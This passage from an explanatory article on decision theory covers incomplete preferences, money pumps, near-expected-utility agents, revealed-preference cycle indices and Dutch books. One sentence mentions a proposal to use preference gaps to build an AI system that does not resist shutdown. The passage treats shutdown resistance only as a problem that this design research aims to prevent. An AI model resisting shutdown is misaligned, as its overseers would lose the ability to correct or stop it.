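The condition in the first row would fail if, for example, somebody predicted the agent's later choices and acted on the prediction. All the results concern finite trees and agents with precise probabilities, and some also assume that preferences stay fixed. Petersen also proves that backward induction does not guarantee opportunism if the agent uses Bradley's rule without looking backwards. The journal *Theory and Decision* has since accepted a paper by Petersen on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

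### Memory and foresight

An agent that forgets what it gave up loses this protection. After the first swap, it has to choose between an album and an egg that it cannot rank, and it may well take the egg. But an agent doesn't have to remember every refusal to stay protected. If its preferences are transitive, it can forget any refused option that is worse than another refused option, because anything worse than the first is also worse than the second. If the agent trades only eggs and albums with cash attached, and can never rank an egg against an album, it only needs to remember the largest sum it has turned down with an egg and the largest it has turned down with an album.

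Even so, the agent's choices now depend on its history in a way that a Markov decision process normally leaves out. Two agents may own the same album and each be offered an egg for it. The one that gave up an egg and $10 to get the album must refuse, while the one that has owned it from the start may accept. The modeller has to include the options each agent has passed up in the state to describe both agents with a single policy.

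An agent that remembers what it turned down can refuse the second swap in the original pump, even if it never expected the offer. Other surprises are harder to handle. Suppose the agent gives up the egg with $10, expecting to get the album, and then finds that it can choose only between the egg with $5 and the egg alone. Both are worse than what it turned down, so it cannot follow Thornley's rule. It loses because it was wrong about the decision tree, and an agent with complete preferences that preferred the album to the egg with $10 would have lost in the same way.

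If the agent is unsure which offers will come but gives each possibility a probability, the unknown offers become chance events in a larger known decision tree, and Petersen's theorems apply. Petersen also extends the rule to offers the agent never thought of, so that it avoids anything worse than what it knew it could have had. The agent may still discover too late that another branch led to a better outcome.

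### Do the gaps survive?

Each option the agent turns down restricts what it will choose later. After giving up the egg and $10 for the album, it won't trade the album for the egg and any sum below $10, just as if it preferred the album. A long enough series of trades might fill in all the gaps in its preferences, and it would then act like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

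Suppose that, after many trades, the most money the agent has turned down is $10 with an egg and $30 with an album. It will refuse an egg with less than $10 and an album with less than $30, but it can still choose either way between an egg with $10 and an album with $30. If later offers raise both amounts, it can choose either way between the new pair. Petersen proves a general version for decision trees that grow in unforeseen ways and contain no chance events. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, its choice will always stay open between at least as many options as there are classes. If the tree grows without adding new outcomes, the agent loses none of its freedom to choose.

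The theorem assumes that comparability is transitive, which may not be true of ordinary preferences with gaps. Most people who cannot rank the egg against the album would prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. They can then compare the egg plus the million with both the egg alone and the album, but they cannot compare the egg alone with the album, so the options no longer divide into classes. A weaker result holds without the assumption, namely that the choice stays open between options the agent cannot rank against each other, as long as none of them is worse than any other option.

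Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the agent would itself want to fill the gaps in its ranking. They picture it as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. The committee therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, as with the egg with $10, the egg alone and the album.

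| Utility | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell point out that both might gain from a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose the first pizza is equally likely to be mushroom or anchovy, and they are then offered one swap, equally likely to be for anchovy or pepperoni. Both always accept pepperoni in place of mushroom, so the four possible plans differ only in which of the two vetoed swaps they allow.

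| Mushroom to anchovy? | Anchovy to pepperoni? | Chances of mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25%, 25%, 50% | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0%, 50%, 50% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Yes | No | 0%, 25%, 75% | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| No | Yes | 25%, 50%, 25% | 2.25 | 2.00 |

The contract moves the committee with vetoes from the first plan to the second, which is better for both members. The chance of anchovy stays at 50%, while the 25% chance of mushroom becomes an extra 25% chance of pepperoni. If pepperoni offers were three times as common as anchovy offers, David would lose too much anchovy by giving up his veto completely. He could instead agree to a random draw that removes the veto with probability 1/3, which again leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this kind is available whenever an agent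 prefers one option to another and can rank neither against a third. They conclude that preferences are stable only if a utility function can represent them.

They concede that John and David behave oddly, since they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They suggest this makes sense if a designer, or evolution, adjusts the agent's preferences in advance. The argument also assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely.

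The gain in the example comes from giving up the vetoes, which are just the habit of keeping what you have. An agent that followed Petersen's rule, and planned before it knew which pizza it would start with, would reject the first plan without any contract, because the second is better by both utility functions. It could adopt any of the other three plans. So the fact that a profitable contract exists does not show that every agent with preference gaps pursues a dominated strategy.

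The table still partly supports Wentworth and Lorell, since each of the three remaining plans fits some complete ranking. The second plan fits an agent that ranks pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. The third fits an agent that ranks anchovy first, and the fourth fits one that ranks it last. The only plan that fits no complete ranking is the one the agent should reject. In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the rule therefore moves the whole process of completing preferences to the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan, and that the agent acts from then on as if its preferences were complete.

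Petersen answers that what an agent chooses is different from what it was permitted to choose. A mule that cannot compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option. The difference shows if someone adds a small bonus to one plan before the agent starts, say 0.1 for both John and David. An agent with complete preferences that was willing to adopt any of the three plans must have been indifferent between them, so it would now have to take the one with the bonus, while an agent with gaps in its preferences could still take any of them.

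Some complete ranking therefore fits what this agent does in the pizza example, but no single ranking fits everything it might do at the start of different decision trees. Which of these facts matters depends on why one cares about the gaps in the agent's ranking. Wentworth had in mind Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to build an AI system that does not resist being shut down, and for that purpose he cares about what the system does after it has picked its plan.

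### Avoiding exploitation without consistency

*On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) looks beyond completeness to other consistency assumptions. It formally defines invulnerability to money pumps as a property of behaviour, and adds a separate requirement, maximal opportunism, to take every opportunity for gain. It proves that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

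A collector who chooses on a whim can avoid exploitation when the decision tree is known. The collector first rules out every plan that would end with the same object as another plan but less money, then picks any remaining plan on a whim and carries it out. The collector may choose the egg over the album, the album over a violin and the violin over the egg, but no dealer can make the collector pay for something that was available for free.

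Cubitt and Sugden also give two conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, lead back to standard theory. An agent that satisfies all three chooses as if from a complete and transitive ranking and obeys the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, which is related to independence, events in which two options have the same result do not affect the choice between them. Opportunism alone does not imply either, so anyone who wants to derive consistent preferences from the threat of money pumps has to defend the two extra conditions.

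The LessWrong essay *Let’s look for coherence theorems* (2023) tried to state and test a coherence theorem after Thornley argued that there are none. In its setup, a single player makes choices over an endless series of turns without knowing some hidden fact about the world. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever the hidden fact is, and better in at least one case. The essay conjectured that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some probabilities over the possible hidden facts and some utility function that respects the player's ranking of outcomes.

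The essay refutes the conjecture with a game. The hidden fact is a whole number. The player can refuse to play, which gives 0, or play and pick a number by counting up to it one turn at a time. Picking the hidden number gives −1, and picking any other number gives +1. These labels only rank the outcomes, so −1 might stand for losing everything.

No other strategy dominates refusing, because any number the player picks might be the hidden one. But refusing does not maximise expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. Let a be the utility gained by winning and b the utility lost by losing, both compared with refusing. Picking a number that has probability p of being the hidden one is better than refusing if

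(1 − p)a > pb, that is, if p < a/(a + b).

The probabilities of infinitely many numbers add up to 1, so some of them must fall below this threshold, however terrible losing is.

One commenter objected that refusing a bet is undominated only because the bet could lose, and that an agent that turns down every good bet for this reason is plainly doing something wrong. The essay's author agreed that a stricter standard than "undominated" might be better, but replied that calling a bet good already assumes probabilities, which are part of what the theorem was meant to establish.

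The counterexample requires infinitely many numbers. Suppose instead that the hidden number lies between 1 and 100 and the player must pick from the same range. Refusing then maximises expected utility for a player who thinks all 100 numbers are equally likely and for whom losing is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. According to the essay, the conjecture holds for single-turn games by the complete class theorem. This must assume finitely many options, because otherwise the player could be allowed to name any whole number in that turn, and the same counterexample would apply. For games with a fixed maximum number of turns, the essay leaves the question open but suggests that they might reduce to the single-turn case.

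## How close is an agent that almost obeys the axioms to an expected utility maximiser?

Some violations of independence are so slight that a small change in the odds would remove them. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, measure how far an agent is from satisfying an axiom. They prove that if all the agent's violations are small, its utilities are close to those of some expected utility maximiser.

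### Measuring the violation

Their first theorem concerns lotteries over d + 1 prizes, so d = 2 when there are three prizes. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, without exception. The agent must rank no lottery above getting the best prize for certain or below getting the worst prize for certain, and it must always prefer to shift probability from the worst prize to the best.

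Under these conditions, every lottery has a score between 0 and 1, defined in the same way as Bangkok's utility of 3/4. A lottery has score p if the agent finds it exactly as good as getting the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise.

For an expected utility maximiser, the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. A fair coin toss between a lottery that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.5 must score 0.7. Under the relaxed axiom, ε-reduction of compound lotteries, if p scores a and q scores b, the mixture λp + (1−λ)q must score within ε of λa + (1−λ)b. With ε = 0.02, the coin toss may score anything between 0.68 and 0.72. An experimenter can estimate ε by asking for indifference points, which economists routinely do.

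Fixing the scale matters because dividing two utility functions by 1,000 also divides the gap between them by 1,000, without changing any choice. Chambers and Echenique therefore use the score as the agent's utility u, with the best prize at 1 and the worst at 0.

Theorem 1 shows that exactly one expected utility function ℓ then agrees with u on every certain prize, and that it differs from u by less than dε on every lottery. For a lottery with m possible prizes, the gap is less than (m−1)ε. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, u and ℓ are always less than 0.04 apart, which is equivalent to a change of four percentage points in the chance of getting the best prize rather than the worst. If one lottery's ℓ value is more than 0.08 higher than another's, the agent must prefer the first lottery.

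The theorem has a partial converse. If an agent's utility is within ε of an expected utility function on the same scale, the agent satisfies the relaxed axiom with 4ε in place of ε. So if an agent violates the axiom by a large amount, no expected utility function on that scale closely approximates its utility.

Chambers and Echenique illustrate the idea with the common ratio lotteries and a formula from cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. An agent who follows the formula, with parameters estimated in earlier research, prefers B to A and C to D, which violates independence. Raising the 25% chance of $3,000 in D to 27% reverses the second preference, and the remaining choices among the four lotteries fit expected utility.

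The ε of Theorem 1 has to cover every mixture, so it is not the same as the two percentage points. By the same formula, a certain $3,000 scores 0.937, so a 25% chance of it should score a quarter of that, 0.234. It scores 0.198, so ε must be at least 0.036 for this agent.

### How the errors add up

The proof builds each lottery from its prizes one step at a time. Take a lottery that gives $4,000 with probability 50%, $3,000 with probability 30% and nothing with probability 20%. Its last two prizes form a smaller lottery with probabilities of 60% and 40%. By the relaxed axiom, the smaller lottery's score differs from the probability-weighted average of its two prizes' scores by less than ε. Mixing it with $4,000 adds another error of less than ε, so the whole lottery's score differs from the weighted average of its prizes' scores by less than 2ε. A lottery with m prizes takes m−1 steps. The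 function ℓ is the weighted average of the prizes' scores.

This count overstates the error because the smaller lottery in the example has only a 50% chance of being played, so only half of its error carries over. If you always set aside the most likely of three prizes first, that prize has a chance of at least 1/3, so at most 2/3 of the smaller lottery's error carries over and the total stays below 5ε/3.

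With more prizes, splitting them into groups of similar size gives a smaller error bound than removing one at a time. Eight prizes take three rounds of halving, so the error stays below 3ε rather than 7ε. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, found the best possible constants for functions that exceed the average by at most a fixed amount. Applying their result to u − ℓ and then to ℓ − u replaces the d in Theorem 1 with a number that grows only logarithmically with the number of prizes.

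Chambers and Echenique also relax independence directly. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, ε-independence requires it to be indifferent between αp + (1−α)r and α′q + (1−α′)r for some α′ that differs from α by less than ε. The exact axiom requires α′ = α. Under ε-independence, their Theorem 2 bounds the gap between u and ℓ by (d+1)²ε. It is an open question whether this theorem has a converse.

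The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.02.

| Number of prizes | Theorem 1, dε | With the constants of Dilworth and colleagues | Theorem 2, (d+1)²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 2.42 |
| 101 | 2.00 | 0.135 | 204 |

Both utility functions lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. If the prizes are sums of money, every different sum counts as a separate prize, and the bound in Theorem 2 soon exceeds 1.

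A short argument that is not in the paper tightens the bounds in the last column. We can replace each part of a two-part mixture, one after the other, with the equally good gamble between the best and worst prizes. Each replacement shifts the odds by less than ε, so the mixture's score differs from the average of its parts' scores by less than 2ε. An agent that satisfies ε-independence and the other conditions of Theorem 1 therefore satisfies the compound-lottery axiom with 2ε, and the gap is below 2dε. For three prizes, this lowers the bound on the gap from 0.18 to 0.08.

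### Unknown probabilities and delayed rewards

Unlike lotteries, bets can have unknown probabilities. Chambers and Echenique value such a bet at the certain sum the agent finds equally good. Independence then requires a half-and-half mixture of two bets to be worth the average of their values. If the agent's value for such a mixture is always within some fixed amount of that average, then there is a single assignment of probabilities under which every bet's expected payoff is within twice that amount of the agent's value for that bet.

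Maxmin preferences do not meet this condition. A maxmin agent considers several sets of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff under any of them. Suppose it thinks a coin's chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It values a $100 bet on heads at $40, and does the same for tails. Half of each bet pays $50 however the coin lands, so the agent values the mixture at $50. Independence requires a value of $40, so the agent violates it by $10. With $1,000 bets, the violation is $100. No fixed sum bounds the violations at all stakes, and no single set of probabilities gives expected payoffs that always stay within a fixed sum of the agent's valuations.

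If the stakes have an upper limit, an expected utility function can still approximate the agent's in a sense. Treating the coin as fair misvalues a bet by a tenth of the difference between its two payoffs, so by at most $100 if no payoff exceeds $1,000. Chambers and Echenique also describe agents whose attitude to unknown odds fades as the stakes rise. In their two examples, the agent's utility stays within one unit of an expected utility function, however large the bets.

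Their results on delay use a theorem by Donald Hyers, which *Hyers–Ulam stability of derivations and linear functions* (2013) states for real numbers. If f(x+y) always differs from f(x) + f(y) by at most ε, then there is a function g that satisfies g(x+y) = g(x) + g(y) exactly and is within ε of f everywhere.

Let f(t) be the factor by which an agent discounts a reward that arrives after t steps. Exponential discounting, f(t) = γᵗ, requires f(s+t) = f(s)f(t). Suppose the ratio of the two sides always lies between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so by Hyers's theorem there is a γ for which log f(t) and log γᵗ differ by at most ε at every delay t.

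For example, suppose an agent discounts exponentially but also takes 5% off any reward that is not immediate, so that f(t) = 0.95γᵗ for every delay t > 0. The ratio is then at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the agent's discount factor stays 5% below an exponential one however long the delay. With hyperbolic discounting, f(t) = 1/(1+t), the ratio is 5.8 for two delays of 10 steps and 51 for two delays of 100 steps, and no exponential curve stays within a fixed factor of f(t) at every delay.

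Under a different measure of the violation, any bounded violation must be zero. Chambers and Echenique prove that if the discount factor f falls steadily towards zero, and 1/f(s+t) differs from 1/(f(s)f(t)) by at most a fixed amount, then discounting is exactly exponential. Both quantities grow without limit as the delays get longer, so a fixed difference allows only an ever smaller percentage error. The agent that takes 5% off every delayed reward fails this condition.

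### What an exploiter can gain

Chambers and Echenique do not apply their theorem to exploitation. The bound below is a new derivation from it, not a published result.

Suppose an agent does not foresee later offers, and accepts a swap whenever the new lottery, with any fee included in its outcomes, has at least as high a utility u as the one it holds. Let η be the largest gap between u and the expected utility function ℓ. Until a chance event occurs, no swap can lower u. After any number of swaps,

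ℓ(end) ≥ u(end) − η ≥ u(start) − η ≥ ℓ(start) − 2η.

With η = 0.04, the agent can therefore lose at most 0.08, measured by ℓ, over a million swaps, the same limit as for a single swap. An agent that starts and ends with a guaranteed prize, with no draw in between, loses nothing, because u and ℓ agree on guaranteed prizes.

A chance event moves the agent from a lottery to one of its parts. This may raise or lower ℓ, but leaves it unchanged on average, because ℓ is an expected utility function. The average of u can fall, however, which gives the exploiter another opportunity to lower ℓ. With k chance events, there are k + 1 stretches of trading, and ℓ falls by at most 2η on average in each, so its expected total fall is at most 2η(k + 1).

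The scheme that moves an agent from D to C, and then from A to B, has one chance event, so the limit is 4η. For the agent with the prospect theory formula, η is at least 0.036, so the limit is at least 0.14. This agent willingly swaps D for C, and if the draw succeeds, it will pay up to about $930 to swap its 80% chance of $4,000 for a certain $3,000. It began with a 25% chance of $3,000 and ends with a 25% chance of about $2,070. That is a large payment for no gain, but in terms of ℓ the agent falls only from 0.234 to 0.200. The loss of 0.034 is about a quarter of the limit.

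The same limit holds for an agent that knows the decision tree and reasons backwards, if we compare its result with refusing every offer. It could always refuse every offer between two chance events, so the plan it chooses has a utility u at least as high as the plan it would reach by refusing. It again gives up at most 2η between one chance event and the next.

The bound becomes useless when there are many chance events. With η = 0.04, it exceeds 1 from the twelfth chance event onwards, and ℓ cannot fall by more than 1. How bad a given fall in ℓ is depends on the range of prizes. If the worst prize is death, a fall of 0.08 is as bad as an extra 8% chance of dying instead of getting the best prize.

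The theorem requires transitivity to hold exactly, so it does not cover agents with cyclic preferences. No score can represent the job candidate who prefers each contract to the one before, because it would have to rise at every step of the cycle and still end where it began. The dean takes $60 from her on every lap, without any chance event, for as long as her preferences remain cyclic. We cannot learn anything about such an agent from a small ε, so economists measure cycles in other ways.

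### Measuring cycles

Economists usually look for cycles in what people buy. Suppose, using numbers from *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024), that a shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2. Later, when apples cost $2 and pears $1, she buys two apples and one pear. She pays $5 each time, when the other basket would have cost $4. If she always prefers having more, no utility function fits both purchases. On both occasions, a trader could sell her the basket she wants for $5 and buy the other from her for $4. He would make $2 in total and end up with the same fruit he started with.

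The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced, is the trader's profit as a share of what the shopper spends. Here it is $2 out of $10, or 20%. For a cycle of n purchases, with basket xₖ bought at prices pₖ, it equals

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first.

The older efficiency index of the economist S. N. Afriat measures how far we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets to make the cycle disappear. Suppose she prefers her basket only to baskets that cost less than a fraction e of what she spent. She spent $5 and the other basket cost $4, so the cycle disappears once e falls to 0.8. Her index is therefore 0.8, and a shopper with no cycles has an index of 1.

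Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that if the index is 0.9, there is a utility function by which the shopper could not have saved much more than 10% on any purchase and been just as well off. By any utility function, she could have saved almost 10% on at least one purchase.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to two years of supermarket checkout data on the food purchases of 494 American households. They grouped the purchases into four-week periods and looked for cycles of up to four periods. They found cycles in 396 households, but a typical cycle would have let a trader take only about 6% of spending, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

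Even these small cycles may not reflect real inconsistency. The researchers used shelf prices, although some shoppers paid less with coupons. When they allowed for price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not reject rational behaviour in a single case. Their test is cautious and tends to miss real violations, but even when they assumed errors only a fifth as large, only about 5% of the cycles were statistically significant. The index also measures what a hypothetical trader could take from these households, and no real trader was trying to do so.

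The two indices can give very different scores to the same purchases, because Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which two of the links are exact ties. With one choice of their numbers, the shopper spends $1.20 and a trader could take 99 cents of it, but Afriat's index is still 1, the score of a fully consistent shopper.

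In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) also objects to the common reading that a shopper with an Afriat index of 0.8 "wastes" 20% of her income. Waste implies that she could have reached the same welfare for less, but it is unclear what welfare means if no utility function fits her choices. He adds that the index can fail to tell a fairly consistent shopper from an erratic one. In his example, Alice and Bob both have an index of 0.8, although Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten and another in the tenth, while Bob switches between the same two sets every period.

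Alice's and Bob's worst cycles also have the same money pump index, 30%, but a trader could profit from Bob more often. Lanier and colleagues propose measuring the total money pump, which is the most a trader could take across all the purchases. If each shopper spends $1 per period, this is 60 cents for Alice and $3 for Bob.

The total needs a restriction, because a trader can sometimes profit from a shopper who has no cycles. For example, someone may buy more food for a festival, despite higher prices, because they enjoy it more then. A trader could still make money by buying the festival basket early at low prices. Lanier and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the trader never to lose money in any round. They prove that the restricted total is zero exactly when some utility function fits all the purchases. It is also easy to compute, unlike ordinary money pump indices, because 26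 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that finding the mean or median index is computationally hard.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends Afriat's index for testing language models and perhaps for training them, since a program can generate any number of shopping problems and check the answers without knowing which are right. He prefers it to the money pump index, which can jump when a model's choices change slightly. He also proves that random prices avoid ties, so that an index of 1 reliably means there are no cycles. In a 2023 experiment that he cites, GPT-3.5 had an average Afriat index above 0.997 on four kinds of budget problem, higher than people in similar studies. The problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, which limited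 the chances of finding a cycle.

An agent could score perfectly on either kind of index without being an expected utility maximiser. An agent that follows the prospect theory formula violates independence but never chooses in a cycle, because the formula gives every lottery a number. Andrews therefore adds a stricter index for choices between investments with uncertain returns. It equals 1 only if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function that never favours risk explain all the choices. He found no study that had run this kind of test on a language model.

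## How much can be won from an agent with inconsistent probabilities?

An agent can also lose for certain because its probabilities contradict each other. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.60 and the chance of no rain at 0.50. It will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. If an opponent sells it both bets, the agent pays 1.10 and exactly one bet pays out, so it loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

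This Dutch book exploits prices that add up to more than 1, and every other violation of the probability laws can be exploited with its own set of bets. For example, if rain and snow cannot both fall on the same day, and an agent prices "rain or snow" below the sum of its prices for rain and for snow, the opponent sells it the two separate bets and buys the combined one. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the probability laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

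The opponent has to sell the bets to the agent, not buy them, because the agent would also sell both at the same prices, collecting 1.10 and paying out 1. He also has to know that the prices conflict, which may take a long calculation if the bets concern mathematics. And the agent has to be willing to accept both bets together, not just either one alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse the pair, because losing both would mean walking home. To avoid this problem, the sums below are small enough, relative to what the agent owns, that money can stand in for utility.

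### Why the stakes need a limit

The same agent loses 100 if the bets pay 1,000 instead of 1, so we can't judge how inconsistent the agent is from the size of the loss unless we fix the size of the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment and divide the sure loss by the amount invested, defined separately for each side. They use both measures again in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), as the incoherent bookmaker's rate of loss and the gambler's rate of profit. Other writers divide the loss by the stakes, meaning the total that changes hands on each bet, which is 1 here.

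| Divide the sure loss of 0.10 by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most the agent can lose on each bet, added up | 0.60 + 0.50 | 0.091 |
| The most the opponent can lose on each bet, added up | 0.40 + 0.50 | 0.111 |
| The sum of the stakes | 2 | 0.05 |
| The largest single stake | 1 | 0.10 |

Both results based on stakes also measure how far the agent's prices are from coherent ones. The nearest coherent prices are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away from the agent's own price. That distance equals the loss per unit staked, and the two changes add up to 0.10, which equals the loss when no single stake may exceed 1. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, established that the second match holds in general. With stakes of at most 1 per bet, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that would make the prices coherent.

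An opponent cannot win more than this because no set of bets at coherent prices loses for certain, and an error in the agent's price for a bet costs it at most the size of the error times the stake. The sure loss therefore cannot exceed the total of the errors when no stake is above 1, or the largest single error when the stakes add up to 1. The duality theorem of linear programming implies that the opponent can always find bets that reach the limit.

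The two limits on stakes give different results for an agent with many opinions. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake about wind, assigning 0.60 to a windy day and 0.50 to a calm one. If each bet has a stake of at most 1, the sure loss doubles to 0.20, but the loss per unit staked remains 0.05. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer to limit each stake because the sure loss then reflects every inconsistency, whereas under the other limit it reflects only the worst one.

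### Is it always better to be more coherent?

If the agent lowers its prices from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.57 and 0.47, its largest sure loss falls from 0.10 to 0.04. De Bona and Staffel see this reduction as a reason for an agent to become more coherent even if it will never be fully coherent.

Moving in the right direction also improves accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth, counting what happened as 1 and what didn't as 0. The original prices score 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't, while the nearest coherent prices score slightly better, at 0.405 and 0.605. De Bona and Staffel proved in earlier work that every incoherent set of probabilities can be made both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever happens.

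A guaranteed improvement may still be the wrong one to choose. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but gives heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each. An opponent can buy both bets from him for 0.40 and collect 1, so Joshua loses 0.30 per unit staked. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Now suppose he has to choose between two options:

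| Option | Heads | Tails | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua uses his probability of 0.2 for heads, he chooses G, which is better on average. If that probability is above 1/3, he chooses F. Setting both probabilities to 0.5 protects him from the Dutch book but lowers his average payoff from this choice by 0.8. He would do better to keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8, which also protects him. Joshua can work out which of his two probabilities is wrong from his knowledge of the coin, but not from the size of the sure loss.

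In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic accepts that becoming more coherent reduces an agent's possible loss from Dutch books, but he objects to ranking agents by how incoherent they are, because updating on new evidence can reverse the ranking. In his example, agents A and B each give a weight to every possible value of θ, a coin's unknown chance of landing tails. Coherent weights would total 1. After tossing the coin once, the agents multiply each weight by the probability of the result at that value of θ.

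| | A's weights | Total | B's weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1/(1−θ) | Infinite | 1/√(θ(1−θ)) | 3.14 |
| After tails | θ/(1−θ) | Infinite | √(θ/(1−θ)) | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1 | √((1−θ)/θ) | 1.57 |

B is closer to coherence before the toss and stays closer if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent but B does not. Both agents responded to the evidence in the same way, so Babic thinks the toss should not change which one we judge more rational.

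Babic's agents leave out the last step of Bayes' rule, dividing the new weights by their total. Without that step, even a coherent agent becomes incoherent. For example, if it starts with a weight of 1 everywhere and sees tails, its weights become θ, which total 1/2. Babic leaves the step out on purpose, because it would remove the incoherence he wants to track. He argues that if agents do divide by the total, all that matters is whether the total is finite, and degrees of incoherence no longer matter. His example therefore counts against ranking agents that never rescale, or whose weights have an infinite total. It does not affect the limit on what an opponent can win from a given set of prices today.

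### A Dutch book over time

An agent whose prices are coherent every day can still lose for certain if its prices today conflict with the prices it expects to have later. The philosopher David Lewis devised the Dutch book that exploits this, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

Suppose an agent now puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.60 and the chance of no rain at 0.40. Tonight it will hear a forecast, which it thinks is equally likely to be wet or dry. It knows that it will raise the chance of rain to 0.70 after a wet forecast and lower it to 0.30 after a dry one. The probability it expects to hold tonight is therefore 0.50 on average, not 0.60. The opponent proposes three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time:

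- Today he sells the agent a bet that pays 1 if it rains, for 0.60.
- Today he also pays the agent 0.50 for a promise to hand over tonight whatever its price for the rain bet is by then.
- Tonight he buys an identical rain bet from the agent at its new price.

| The agent's gains and losses | Wet forecast | Dry forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Today: pays 0.60, receives 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Tonight: sells a rain bet | +0.70 | +0.30 |
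| Tonight: keeps its promise | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Tomorrow: the two rain bets cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Lewis's original version applies to an agent that plans a wrong response to one piece of news. In an example adapted from De Bona and Staffel, an agent gives a probability of 0.80 to a wet forecast and 0.40 to a wet forecast followed by rain. Its conditional probability of rain given a wet forecast is therefore 0.40/0.80 = 0.50. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating, the agent should adopt 0.50 as its probability of rain when it hears a wet forecast, but it plans to adopt 0.40.

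The opponent sells the agent two bets. The first costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the forecast is wet and it rains. The second costs 0.08 and pays 0.40 if the forecast is dry. If the forecast is dry, the agent has paid 0.48 and gets back 0.40. If the forecast is wet, the opponent buys back the first bet at the agent's new price, which is also 0.40. The agent loses 0.08 either way, which is the error in its plan (0.10) times the probability of a wet forecast (0.80).

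An agent that plans to conditionalize is safe from such schemes, as long as the possible pieces of news don't overlap. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed that when they do overlap, an opponent can sometimes exploit even an agent that conditionalizes. The opponent also needs to know the agent's plan. If the agent has no plan and simply ends up with the wrong probability, the opponent cannot design a scheme against it in advance.

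An agent that looks ahead can avoid the three trades, since it won't pay 0.60 now for a bet it expects to sell tonight for 0.50 on average. But the opponent can charge it up front, as in the money pumps. If the agent already owns a rain bet, it will pay the opponent almost 0.10 today not to come back tonight and offer to buy the bet for slightly more than its new price.

Expecting to change one's mind in this way can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives William Talbott's example of a woman who is 99% sure that she had spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, so she expects to put the probability at 10% in a year, when she will have forgotten the evening. In David Christensen's example, a man has taken a drug that will soon convince him that he can fly. Neither should adopt the later probability now. Both violate Reflection, which requires an agent's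 present probabilities to agree with those it expects to hold, and an opponent could build a Dutch book against either.

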